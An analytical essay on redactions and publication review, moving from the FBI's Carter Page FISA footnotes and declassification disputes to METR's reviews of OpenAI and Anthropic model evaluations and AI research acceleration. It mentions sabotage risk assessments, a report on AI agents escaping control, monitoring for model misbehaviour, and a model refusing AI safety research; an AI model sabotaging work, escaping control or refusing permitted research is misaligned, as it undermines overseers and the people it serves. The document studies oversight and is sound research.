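The Justice Department inspector general's report on the FBI's applications to monitor Carter Page is a good test case for these questions because the government later released some of the redacted text. The applications relied partly on reports about Donald Trump and Russia by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer whose research Democrats had funded. Steele's main informant collected claims from other people. If Russian intelligence had fed false stories to any of those people, the FBI might have presented Russian disinformation to a court.

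The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Four FISA Applications* (2019) does well on the first question. Black bars mark the cuts, and footnote numbers remain in the text even where a whole footnote is missing. It does worse on the next two questions. The introduction describes "limited redactions" of information that agencies had found classified or too sensitive to release, but it doesn't specify which reason applies to each cut or whether any of the missing text affected the findings.

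The review was fairly quick. Horowitz, the Justice Department's inspector general, gave the department and the FBI his factual findings in September, and the first edition his office published was stamped as cleared on 8 December, the day before its release. On 20 December, less than two weeks later, the office restored the dates of the applications and some information about "Person 1", one of the people behind Steele's claims, after the department and the FBI made new decisions about what was classified.

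A reader who asked the five questions that month would probably have been only mildly worried. But two Republican committee chairmen, Grassley and Johnson (2020), had read the classified version. On 28 January 2020 they wrote to Attorney General William Barr that parts of the public version were "misleading because they are contradicted by relevant and probative classified information" in four redacted footnotes. They identified the footnotes only in a separate classified letter.

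The Federalist (2020), a conservative website, tried to work out which footnotes the senators meant. It ruled out footnotes whose redactions seemed to protect FBI methods and those whose contents it could guess, and settled on numbers 302, 342, 347 and 350. It got three right and missed the senators' fourth, number 334. The website could do this only because the report showed where text had been cut.

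Barr's department released most of three footnotes in early April but withheld footnote 342. According to The Federalist's *Declassified Info* (2020), the department said footnote 342 raised "unique and significant concerns" because it dealt with a foreign government's possible attempts to penetrate a company or people linked to Steele. The senators also appealed to Richard Grenell, the acting Director of National Intelligence. They told him that some intelligence officials were worried about declassifying parts of the footnotes, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *GOP Senators Say Intel Officials Are ‘Concerned’ About Declassifying FISA Report Footnotes*. On 15 April Grenell sent them newly declassified text from 39 footnotes, including number 342 (ODNI (2020)).

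| Footnote | What the public report said by late December 2019 | What the April 2020 releases added |
|---|---|---|
| 302 | The FBI had an open counterintelligence investigation of Person 1 when it first applied to monitor Page | Earlier that month, a document had circulated in the FBI team linking Person 1 to suspected Russian intelligence contacts and repeating a rumour that Person 1 was a former Russian intelligence officer |
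| 334 | Steele's main informant described the information as hearsay, some of it from conversations with friends over beers | The informant did not regard these contacts as a network of sources, but as friends |
| 342 | An FBI analyst thought miscommunication, exaggeration or misrepresentation might explain why Steele's reports did not match his informant's account | Russian intelligence may have targeted Steele's company, and two people affiliated with it knew about his research by early July 2016. The analyst had no information that it had penetrated his sources |
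| 350 | A senior FBI official saw no sign of a Russian disinformation campaign in Steele's reports by May 2017 | Three reports, dated January and February 2017, had raised that possibility |

Footnote 350 makes the biggest difference. The body of the report quotes Bill Priestap, who ran the FBI's counterintelligence division, as saying that the FBI "didn't have any indication whatsoever" by May 2017 that Russia was running disinformation through Steele. The public could also read his argument that Russia favoured Trump and had no obvious reason to spread damaging stories about him, but could not read about the three reports that pointed the other way.

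In December 2019, a reader would have concluded that the FBI had worried about disinformation in general, found no sign of it, and perhaps not looked hard enough. The inspector general's remark that "more should have been done" referred to Steele's contacts with intermediaries of Russian oligarchs. In April 2020, the reader would have learned that the FBI team had received warnings about particular claims. The FBI still relied on Steele when it renewed the surveillance in April and June 2017, after the date of the last warning.

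Grassley and Johnson were therefore right that the public version was misleading on this point. The inspector general had included the evidence against Priestap's statement, but the redaction removed it and left the statement in place. The redaction was more misleading because the footnote followed a passage about Steele's connections to a Russian oligarch, so the missing details seemed to be about oligarchs, as The Federalist pointed out.

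The senators' case was weaker for footnote 334, because the public text already made much the same point. They also overstated what the released footnotes showed when they said, in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *IG Footnotes*, that the FBI's "central piece of evidence was most likely tainted with Russian disinformation". The first two warnings concerned only a limited part of Steele's reporting, about Trump's lawyer Michael Cohen. The third relayed a claim by someone with reported ties to both Trump and Russia, but according to the footnote, there was no information that this person had special access to Russian intelligence.

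The New York Times' *New Details Hint at Risk of Russian Misinformation in Dossier* (2020) observed that Steele was also trying to find out what Russian intelligence was doing, so he would have needed sources in touch with people who knew. The released material is more ambiguous than Trump's supporters had claimed, and at times damaging to his account, according to emptywheel's *The DOJ IG Footnotes Show FBI Doing What They Do*. Readers still can't settle the matter, because the footnote doesn't reveal who supplied the first two warnings.

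The two-stage release also showed that a redacted date, though easy to overlook, can hide whether officials knew something in time to act on it. According to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, the first batch left out the exact dates when the FBI had learned of the warnings. Without those dates, nobody outside government could tell whether the FBI knew about them before it renewed the surveillance.

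Many of the other 35 footnotes mattered less. Four contain nearly the same sentence, about officials also authorising surveillance of Page overseas, and three disclose that the FBI had conducted physical searches. These are methods that an agency would understandably want to protect. One footnote says only that the FBI team had been unaware of Steele's connections to a Russian oligarch, which the public report already said on another page.

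Suspicious readers can also read too much into a redaction. In the December version, footnote 296 said that Steele's account of his old job matched the FBI's application, but that someone had told the FBI something different. The next words, which were blacked out, turned out to say that Steele had held a "moderately senior" position instead of a "high-ranking" one. This was a real discrepancy, but a reader could easily have imagined something worse.

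The 39 footnotes are not a representative sample of what agencies remove. Two vocal critics of the FBI's Russia investigation chose the first four because they thought the hidden text contradicted the public report, and officials appointed by Trump, whose campaign the FBI had investigated, decided what to release. That selection probably makes the redactions look worse than average. But agencies may fight hardest to keep the most damaging text secret, in which case it is still hidden. Readers therefore can't use text released later to estimate how often cuts mislead, even when it proves that a particular cut did.

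### Two audits of classification

Auditors can avoid some of this problem by choosing the documents themselves. The Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010 required inspectors general at agencies with original classification authority to carry out two reviews of whether officials were classifying information properly.

For the first of these audits, in 2013, the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General conducted more than 100 interviews, reviewed ten classification guides and examined 141 classified documents that the department had created in fiscal year 2012. The auditors found wrongly classified information in several documents, but no sign of widespread misclassification. They made 14 recommendations, including better training. They didn't compare the department with other agencies, so they could not tell whether two agencies would classify the same fact in the same way.

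The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Follow-up Audit of the Department of Justice’s Implementation* (2016) drew on interviews, the department's own reports of its classification decisions, and its new guidance, training and marking software. The office had by then closed 11 of the 14 recommendations. The number of original classification decisions had fallen from 4,455 in fiscal year 2013 to none in 2015, mostly because of a change in labelling rather than a cut in secrecy. Officials had been recording decisions as original when they were repeating earlier ones.

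One of the remaining problems the auditors found is relevant to redactions. Under the Drug Enforcement Administration's practices, the same information could be unclassified in an investigative file and classified in an intelligence report. The sentence about Steele and the oligarch was a similar case, because the FBI or another agency had objected to information in a footnote even though the public could read it in the body of the same report.

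The audits make it plausible that some black bars in a long oversight report are mistakes, but they can't show how many. The 2013 sample was small, "several" doesn't give a rate, and the auditors were mainly checking whether officials had followed the classification rules, not whether the rules kept too much secret. Officials also have a stronger motive to withhold material when reviewing a report that criticises their own agency than when marking ordinary paperwork. They may take more care with such a report, though, because the overseer can argue back, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

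### Selective declassification in 2025

Officials can also mislead the public by choosing what to release. The House committee's majority did this in 2018 when it published its memo on Page almost a month before the minority's reply came out. In July 2025 the Trump administration declassified several older documents connected with the 2016 election. Its supporters saw this as overdue openness, while its critics saw it as a political use of secrets.

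The supporters' best example is a classified appendix to the Justice Department inspector general's 2018 report on the FBI's investigation of Hillary Clinton's private email server. The public report said that the FBI had considered seeking the department's permission to review certain highly classified materials but had not done so. The appendix added that the FBI had obtained thumb drives from a confidential source and that a draft FBI memo recommended analysing them to assess the security risks from Clinton's server, according to the Washington Examiner's *FBI ignored key evidence in Clinton email investigation, DOJ watchdog reveals*. The Daily Signal's *Clinton Email Investigation Omitted One Crucial Piece of Evidence, Declassified Report Finds* quotes the appendix as saying that the FBI had never reviewed "the vast majority of this data".

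The 2018 sentence was accurate, but readers could not have known how much it left out. The FBI also had a respectable reason for caution, because officials feared that the drives contained privileged material belonging to victims. The Senate Judiciary Committee sent questions about the appendix in October 2018 but got no meaningful answer, and Grassley and Johnson later asked Trump to declassify it. The Justice Department and other agencies declassified it at Grassley's request, and he published it on 21 July 2025 (The Washington Times (2025)).

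The release two days later was much more contentious. Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, published a report that Republicans on the House Intelligence Committee had compiled in 2017 and finished in 2020. It criticised the intelligence agencies' January 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the election. Gabbard said Trump had decided to declassify it, CBS News reported.

Supporters could point to specific allegations in the House report. According to the Washington Examiner, it says that five CIA analysts and a principal drafter produced the final assessment in a rush, with little input from other agencies. It also says that John Brennan, then the CIA's director, pushed to include unverified material over the objections of other CIA officials. If these allegations are right, the public had good reason to want them. They stayed secret for almost five years after the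 report was finished. ODNI's *New Evidence Uncovers Obama-Directed Creation of False Intelligence Report* (2025) went much further, accusing the Obama administration of manufacturing the assessment as part of a "years-long coup" against Trump.

Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, objected that the report was partisan and that releasing it was dangerous. In *Statement of Vice Chairman Warner on DNI Gabbard’s Release* (2025), he said that publication put at risk some of the most sensitive sources and methods used to spy on Russia. Outsiders can't check that claim any more than they can check an agency's reasons for a redaction. The timing supports the charge of partisanship. *Gabbard releases more Russia documents to accuse Obama of ‘manufacturing’ intelligence* (Herb and Lillis) noted that Gabbard released the report the day after Trump accused Obama of treason.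 A spokesman for Obama had called the allegations accompanying an earlier batch of documents "ridiculous and a weak attempt at distraction".

A reader can test such a release by comparing the document with what officials say about it. Tucker (2025) explained in *DNI lashes out at Obama administration on Russia investigation* that the House report does not dispute that Russia interfered in the election. The report alleges failings in how officials reached a conclusion about President Vladimir Putin, yet Gabbard presented it as undercutting the case for interference. Such failings can come from analysts doing poor work under pressure, without anyone having plotted a coup.

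A reader can also compare a redacted report with older public ones. In 2019 the inspector general disclosed that the FBI's leaders wanted Steele's reporting in the same assessment, that the CIA viewed it as "internet rumor", and that a short summary went into an appendix. If Steele's reporting was the unverified material that Brennan allegedly pushed for, the two accounts differ on who wanted it included, and a reader would need the underlying records to decide between them.

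The administration continued to release material. On 31 July the Justice Department sent Congress the declassified appendix to special counsel John Durham's report on the FBI's Russia investigation. The CIA (2025) described the release as part of Trump's directive for "maximum transparency". A year later the administration released records about China and the 2020 election. *Trump stretches declassified China intelligence into broader 2020 election claims* (DiMolfetta, 2026) found that the records added details about Chinese intelligence collection on American voters and about disagreements among analysts, but did not undercut the longstanding findings on that election.

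## The terms on which AI developers review outside evaluators' reports

AI developers have no power to classify information, so a company that wants to stop outsiders from publishing what it has shown them has to get them to agree beforehand, usually in a nondisclosure agreement. Evaluators, the outside groups that test AI models or check a company's safety claims, often sign an agreement with a publication review clause. The clause lets the company read the evaluator's report before release and ask for changes, and sometimes lets it block publication.

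Developers also publish risk reports, their own assessments of how dangerous their models are, and may remove trade secrets before publication. A company needs a better justification for cutting material from an evaluator's review than from its own report, because the review is someone else's judgment of the company. Most of the public evidence about both practices comes from METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI systems.

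### What an evaluator signs

In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with groups that test its models before release. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), an evaluator can use its work in research and publications if the use is not commercial and reveals none of OpenAI's confidential information without written permission. The evaluator must also submit the text to OpenAI and get written approval before publishing it.

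The contract defines confidential information so broadly that it can include an evaluator's own test results. The definition covers any model that OpenAI has not released, everything such a model produces, and any work that the evaluator created or discovered by using it. Whether a model counts as unreleased depends on the date the evaluator proposes to publish, so results often become easier to release after a launch. But the contract treats each version of a model separately. If an evaluator found a serious fault in an early version in May, and OpenAI released a corrected version in June, the results from the early version would still be confidential because the public never got that version.

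Another excerpt makes the terms of the agreement confidential too. An evaluator bound by it could not tell readers what OpenAI was entitled to remove, unless the company agreed or had already made the terms public. A third, less restrictive excerpt ends the duty of secrecy two years after a disclosure, except for trade secrets, and allows the evaluator to comply with a court order. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, and an evaluator may not have signed all of them.

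None of the excerpts limits OpenAI's reasons for refusing approval, gives it a deadline, or names anyone to settle a dispute. Agencies reviewing a PCLOB report at least need a legal ground for each cut.

Evaluators accept these terms because they want access. OpenAI has given them early versions of models, versions with fewer safeguards, some of its own test results, and the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it answers. A group that refuses to sign can test the public version after launch, but by then the company has already decided to release it. Evaluators can also have good reason to want the developer to review a report, since they may not know which technical detail would help a competitor, much as a committee's staff may not know which detail would expose a source. METR considers it "very reasonable" for developers to check reports for accidental leaks of this kind.

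Money can add to an evaluator's dependence on the company. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or in free use of its models, and promises that payment never depends on the results. Some assessors decline the offer. METR takes no funding from AI companies, although it uses significant free access to their models. It still needs the companies' cooperation for its next evaluation, which gives it some reason to avoid a dispute over a paragraph in its report.

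### OpenAI's approval of METR's posts

METR got access to an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI programming model, on 4 November 2025, and sent OpenAI a preliminary report for review ten days later. In a note at the top of the published version, METR said that it had worked under a standard nondisclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. Checking for trade secrets is a good reason to involve lawyers, but a weaker reason to involve communications staff, whose usual job is to look after the company's reputation.

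METR explained in a footnote that it had an "informal understanding" with OpenAI that the company would check for confidential material and intellectual property, but would not approve conclusions about safety or risk. METR wrote that it had changed no conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review. It was free to publish anything that depended only on access that had since become public. But it acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have stopped it from publishing any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so it advised the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

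At least one step in the report relied on such information. METR wanted an upper limit on how capable OpenAI's models might become over the next six months. It measured capability by how long people take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time, and settled on a limit of 20 hours. The calculation depended on how long OpenAI might have been using similarly capable models internally before releasing one. METR assumed 60 days, and later received confidential information that made it more confident in the 20-hour limit. In its published list of OpenAI's assurances, METR says only that the company "shared confidential information related to our assumptions". Readers have to trust METR that the information supported the limit. If the information had pointed to a much higher limit, OpenAI could have stopped METR from publishing that conclusion.

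OpenAI says it checks outside reports for factual accuracy as well as confidentiality, which is a broader review than METR describes. Accuracy checks are useful, but an evaluator, unlike the Justice Department's inspector general, can't overrule a claim that one of its findings is wrong. Under the published contract terms, the evaluator needs OpenAI to approve the whole text. The narrower review METR describes depends on an informal understanding, which would be hard to enforce if OpenAI's lawyers later disagreed.

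The redactions in METR's earlier report on GPT-5 give some idea of what evaluators leave out. Lucas Sato of METR listed them in reply to a reader on the forum LessWrong. METR had removed some details and exact wording of an "assurance checklist", a set of assumptions it had asked OpenAI to confirm. It also removed some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report it had sent to OpenAI on 1 August. Sato repeated METR's statement that the redactions had not affected its conclusions, a materiality statement that is more useful alongside his list. The extracts may be the greatest loss, since another researcher could have used them to check METR's reading of the model's behaviour.

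The terms had hardly changed by June 2026, when METR published its evaluation of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's communications and legal team again had to approve the post, and METR repeated its explanation almost word for word, including the admission that OpenAI could have blocked some conclusions. This time OpenAI had also told METR about incidents inside the company, which METR considered when judging how well OpenAI could detect misbehaviour by its models. Such evidence makes an evaluation better informed, but under these terms it also lets the company block a larger share of the evaluator's conclusions.

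### Anthropic's cuts to its own risk reports

Anthropic has let METR examine its redactions as well as its arguments. In August 2025 it shared a draft of a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR received both the full text and the edited public version, and Anthropic asked it to comment publicly on the cuts without revealing anything confidential. The first readers of the Carter Page report had no such outside reviewer to tell them whether the redactions mattered.

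METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed the redactions on four criteria. METR used the same criteria in March 2026 for Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*.

| Criterion | What METR asked | 2025 pilot report | 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | What did Anthropic remove, and how much? | Relatively small technical details about filtering training data, training models, differences between model generations, and internal research | Five passages, each with a footnote marking the cut |
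| Justification | Are the publicly stated reasons right? | Yes. Anthropic cited the risk of misuse and commercial sensitivity | Largely. Anthropic cited "intellectual property protection" for four passages and "public safety reasons" for one. METR had comments on two of the labels |
| Balance | Do the cuts fairly weigh the company's legitimate interests against society's interest in transparency? | Yes | Yes, although Anthropic could have published part of one passage at little cost |
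| Materiality | Did the missing text matter to METR's disagreements with the report? | METR considered only the details comparing the capabilities of different models material to its assessment | The missing text had no large influence on METR's conclusions |

The materiality test led to a change in the pilot report. Anthropic had removed its evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR thought readers needed some of this to understand why it agreed with the report, and recommended a summary. The final version mentioned that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective computing power used for training, and some details about the difference between Opus 4 and 4.1, but it published neither. METR agreed that both should stay secret, and disclosed that it could not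 directly verify such estimates. The public therefore had to rely on METR's assessment of an estimate for which METR itself relied on Anthropic.

METR's comments on the labels for the Opus 4.6 redactions were more about accuracy than disclosure. Accuracy matters because a vague label makes a redaction harder to question. One of the four passages removed to protect intellectual property contained no intellectual property, although METR agreed that it was commercially sensitive. Commercial sensitivity is a much broader category, since almost any bad news about a product could hurt sales. For the passage removed for public safety, METR would have preferred the label "public safety and operational security reasons".

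The criteria apply only to text that Anthropic wrote and then removed. While reviewing the Opus 4.6 report, METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions, but it did not assess whether Anthropic should have published the information in its answers. Some of the answers changed the review. For example, Anthropic had reported that the model refused to help with AI safety research much less often than its predecessors, and METR wanted to know why before giving this result much weight. Anthropic explained the cause privately, and METR dropped the objection. Readers know that METR found the explanation satisfactory, but they don't know what it was, and the risk report has no redaction to show that it was left out.

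### Anthropic's review of METR's text

METR also had to submit its reviews of these risk reports to Anthropic before publishing them. The two organisations had a mutual nondisclosure agreement, and METR thought it was reasonable for Anthropic to expect this because METR had seen so much sensitive material. For the 2025 pilot, METR had an informal understanding with Anthropic, as it did with OpenAI, that the company would check for leaks and would not approve conclusions. Anthropic made no changes to the pilot review and agreed to link to it.

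The published review still listed fewer issues than an earlier version, with 3 significant and 9 minor issues, down from 6 and 17. METR explained that Anthropic had dealt with some of its objections by revising the risk report or answering questions, and that a few issues were new. This is a good result if Anthropic really fixed the problems, but the public could not see most of METR's original objections and had to trust METR that the answers were adequate.

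METR was more open about this in 2026. Anthropic sent it a report on Opus 4.6 on 11 February and a revised one on 3 March, and METR published a separate review of each. The second review omits two significant and six minor issues from the first, along with one that private correspondence had already resolved. Both reviews list what METR removed, and METR (2026) recommended that people read the first. Readers can see which criticisms METR dropped after Anthropic's revisions and judge whether it was right to drop them.

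According to the same reviews, Anthropic's editorial control over METR's text was "primarily" for removing sensitive information, and METR could tell readers about any removals. But Anthropic could also veto publication of the whole review. In return, METR could say publicly at any time that it was reviewing the risk report. This gave METR some protection, because people who knew about the review would notice if it never appeared, though they wouldn't know what METR had found.

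Anthropic's check led to one change. METR reworded its description of a minor issue to reveal less about how Opus 4.6 differed in scale and training from its predecessor, Opus 4.5. This was probably the passage where METR objected that the two models might differ too much for the older one's good behaviour to be reassuring. METR kept the objection but presumably gave less of the evidence for it. Rewording leaves no visible trace, so readers know about the change only because METR reported it in an appendix, where it added that none of its major conclusions depended on the missing information.

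Anthropic removed five passages from its own report and got one passage of METR's reworded. The rewording is a little more troubling, even though METR thought it harmless, because the reworded sentence criticized Anthropic's argument.

### The critical review of May 2026

METR's next review of an Anthropic risk report was considerably more critical, so it is better evidence of how the company used its powers. It covered the section on AI systems automating research and development in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic argued, mainly from a survey of 16 employees, that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6 or any less capable Anthropic model causing a catastrophe by automating this work. METR agreed that the risk was very low but called the evidence "inadequate to establish this".

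The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance of less than 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero. Five people initially chose higher answers. Anthropic contacted them, and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

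Anthropic told METR privately that one of the five had never directly given a new answer. METR published this and objected that the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* also quotes the survey's title and opening sentence, which Anthropic had shared in correspondence. METR thought the wording might have encouraged employees to play down the model's abilities. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or asked METR to remove these details as confidential, but it did neither, and METR reported that there were no redactions.

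The risk report itself had no redactions that Anthropic wanted METR to comment on, so METR did not apply its four criteria. Yet the report relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, including internal tests, the full survey, and Anthropic's monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up its research. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out. A count of redactions would make this report look more open than the pilot, although METR had more complaints about its evidence.

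METR needed evidence beyond the original risk report to agree with Anthropic's conclusion. Relying on that report alone, it "would likely disagree." But METR also had its own test results, and the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports that the model had automated an important field of research.

This review was uncomfortable for Anthropic to allow, and its publication is evidence against the idea that companies use publication review to suppress criticism. It doesn't show what would happen if an evaluator concluded that a model was dangerous. In each of the reports described above on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, METR concluded that the risks it examined were low or that the model fell short of the most worrying capabilities. A company has little reason to veto a report that criticises its methods but supports its decision to release a model.

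Evaluators would also find it hard to replace a blocked report with informal warnings. METR's February 2026 account of its security describes a confidentiality policy under which staff should not comment on AI developers based on non-public information. The rule prevents accidental leaks and unfair hints about one company's models. It also means they should not give vague public warnings like Senator Wyden's.

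METR has said the veto is part of a process it is still piloting. In March and May 2026, it wrote that it wanted to limit publication review to redactions, and that October it set out a general policy for its work with AI companies.

### Other evaluators and government institutes

Less is public about other evaluators' terms. OpenAI says it checked two more reports for confidentiality and accuracy before the evaluators published them, one by Apollo Research on o1 and one by Irregular on GPT-5. It doesn't say whether it asked for changes. METR's notes are more informative because they describe what the company could have done as well as what it did.

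OpenAI also summarises outsiders' findings in system cards, the documents it publishes about new models. In a statement in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the company mentioned its work with the British and American government AI institutes, then said it reports the findings of outside assessors "where possible and relevant". OpenAI decides what its system cards include, so a short summary there can be accurate and still omit the finding that the evaluator considered most important. This is a good reason for evaluators to publish their own reports.

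Government institutes have another reason for secrecy. A detailed account of how testers got a model to do something dangerous could help others do the same. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, published a summary of a discussion among government institutes that recognised this tension and called what evaluators should share "an open question". A company's consent would not settle that question, because the danger is to the public.

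METR has also worked on terms that gave companies less control. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a newsletter post that recommends METR's pilot risk assessment as a model for Congress, says the companies had "no approval rights over the final report". OpenAI appears to have taken part in the pilot, because when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave it updated answers to the pilot's questionnaire. If so, OpenAI accepted a report it had no right to approve, but then kept the right to approve METR's next post about one of its models.

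## The 2026 outside assessment of AI research at Anthropic and its redactions

By the autumn of 2026, METR had terms closer to the ones it wanted. Anthropic could still remove confidential facts from METR's reports, but METR could tell readers when it had done so and whether the removals mattered. The first big test of these terms was METR's assessment, published on 5 November, of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The published version kept METR's main conclusions, but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

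If AI systems do much of the work of building new ones, each generation could help produce the next one faster, leaving everyone else less time to prepare. Outsiders can hardly study this on their own. They can test a model after its release, but only the developer sees how the research behind it is going. Chan and Huamani (2026) pointed out in the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that AI companies have been the main source of information about the technology and its risks, and that the Trump administration has encouraged them to police themselves.

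### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic invited METR to do the assessment, which ran from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the staffing at about two and a half full-time equivalents. METR held around fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the company's use of AI. As usual, METR took no payment beyond free use of the models, which it used mostly to analyse the data. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

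Anthropic gave METR much more access than an evaluator needs to test a finished model. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR as calling the access "unprecedented" and saying that it included measurements from different stages of training, scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model.

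Anthropic widened METR's access while this work was going on. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team now had "employee-like access" and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools. A Japanese news report by 春夏冬, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), said they could use nearly the same systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team and that the company could not veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic could still require some redactions, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) noted. Giving up the veto was a real concession, because Anthropic had held one over METR's reviews that spring.

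As part of the inquiry, METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped the check midway through the project, before METR had reached any conclusion. The abandoned check left no text to redact, so readers know about it only because METR told them.

### The right to redact and the right to say so

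METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with the terms for redaction. Anthropic could redact any non-public information in the text. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so, and whether any of METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted information. METR linked its right to disclose this to the approach to transparency in its risk assessment policy, published three weeks earlier, on 14 October.

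These two rules address the worst outcome under the old veto, that a critical review might never appear. They also let METR warn readers about cuts that readers could not have noticed. But they leave Anthropic with a great deal of power. Nearly everything METR learned in eleven weeks was non-public, and Bot Mutiny describes the right to redact as unilateral, so Anthropic did not need METR's agreement for any cut. If Anthropic had removed twice as much, METR's remedy would have been to tell readers so.

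Anthropic received the full report on 22 October, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026). The public version came out on 5 November, so the review took two weeks at most.

METR then used its right to comment. In November it wrote that it had been able to "freely share our highest-level conclusions about risk", but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. By contrast, in its spring *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on the risk of AI agents escaping control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR had written that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted otherwise.

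METR also undertook to account for every important cut, either in a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss or in a note at the relevant place. Most readers of a redacted government report learn considerably less about what was removed. But METR said some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing the information Anthropic had asked it to remove.

### What METR could and could not discuss

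METR estimated that Anthropic is probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that the research group Epoch AI uses to combine many benchmarks into one scale. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, the company makes roughly as much progress in one year as it previously made in two (Bot Mutiny).

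Some of this information was new to the public. The calculation included unreleased models, and Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, thought they made an important difference. With only the released models, one could argue that progress had jumped once, with a model called Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The unreleased models' scores don't fit that account, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

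Still, a careful reader of the published numbers might conclude that the figure is well below two. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and an analysis that included models from all developers gave 1.4. METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The benchmarks are also running out of questions that the best models get wrong, which makes further progress harder to measure.

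The withheld evidence would presumably have helped to narrow this down. Here are the categories that Bot Mutiny reports from METR's table, next to the published findings they seem most relevant to:

| Question | What METR published | What it could not describe publicly |
|---|---|---|
| How fast are the models improving? | About twice the earlier rate, with AECI as the main evidence | Key intermediate measures |
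| Why did progress speed up? | AI probably caused a majority of the increase, perhaps 80%. Faster growth in training compute did not cause it | Estimates of algorithmic progress, meaning gains from better methods instead of more computing power |
| Could it speed up further? | METR found no clear bottleneck | Details of the bottlenecks it considered |
| What comes next? | AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, but researchers saw "signs of life" | Forecasts |

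For policymakers, the redacted bottleneck analysis is probably the most serious loss. Suppose AI had made Anthropic's programmers five times faster, but the company still had to wait two months for each large training run. That wait would limit how much research could speed up, however good the programming became. METR looked for limits like this and found no clear one. This conclusion is alarming if it is right, but readers can't see which possible limits METR examined or how confidently it ruled them out.

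METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration is similarly hard to redo. METR called the guess substantially uncertain and thought other factors had probably contributed to the speedup in late 2025. An economist who wanted to redo the estimate would need to know how much progress came from new methods and how much AI had helped to find them. The report gives no figures for separate stages of training.

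Mowshowitz read METR as hinting that it had a stronger case than it could publish. This reading has some support. By Mowshowitz's account, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, so the evidence apparently persuaded people who began as sceptics. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it. A second opinion is most useful when evidence is ambiguous, because another group might interpret the same measurements differently.

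### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

On the same day, METR published a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had released the risk report in August, and METR had read the private version as well as the public one. Comparing the two gives a rare view of how a company's confidential account of its research can differ from its published one.

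Anthropic had said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. By then, its models were writing a "large majority" of the code it added to its products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

The private version was less definite. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate in it was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR worked through the private version's figures and found that one leading indicator put the acceleration at 1.97. METR thought it would have been more informative to describe the result as about two than as less than two.

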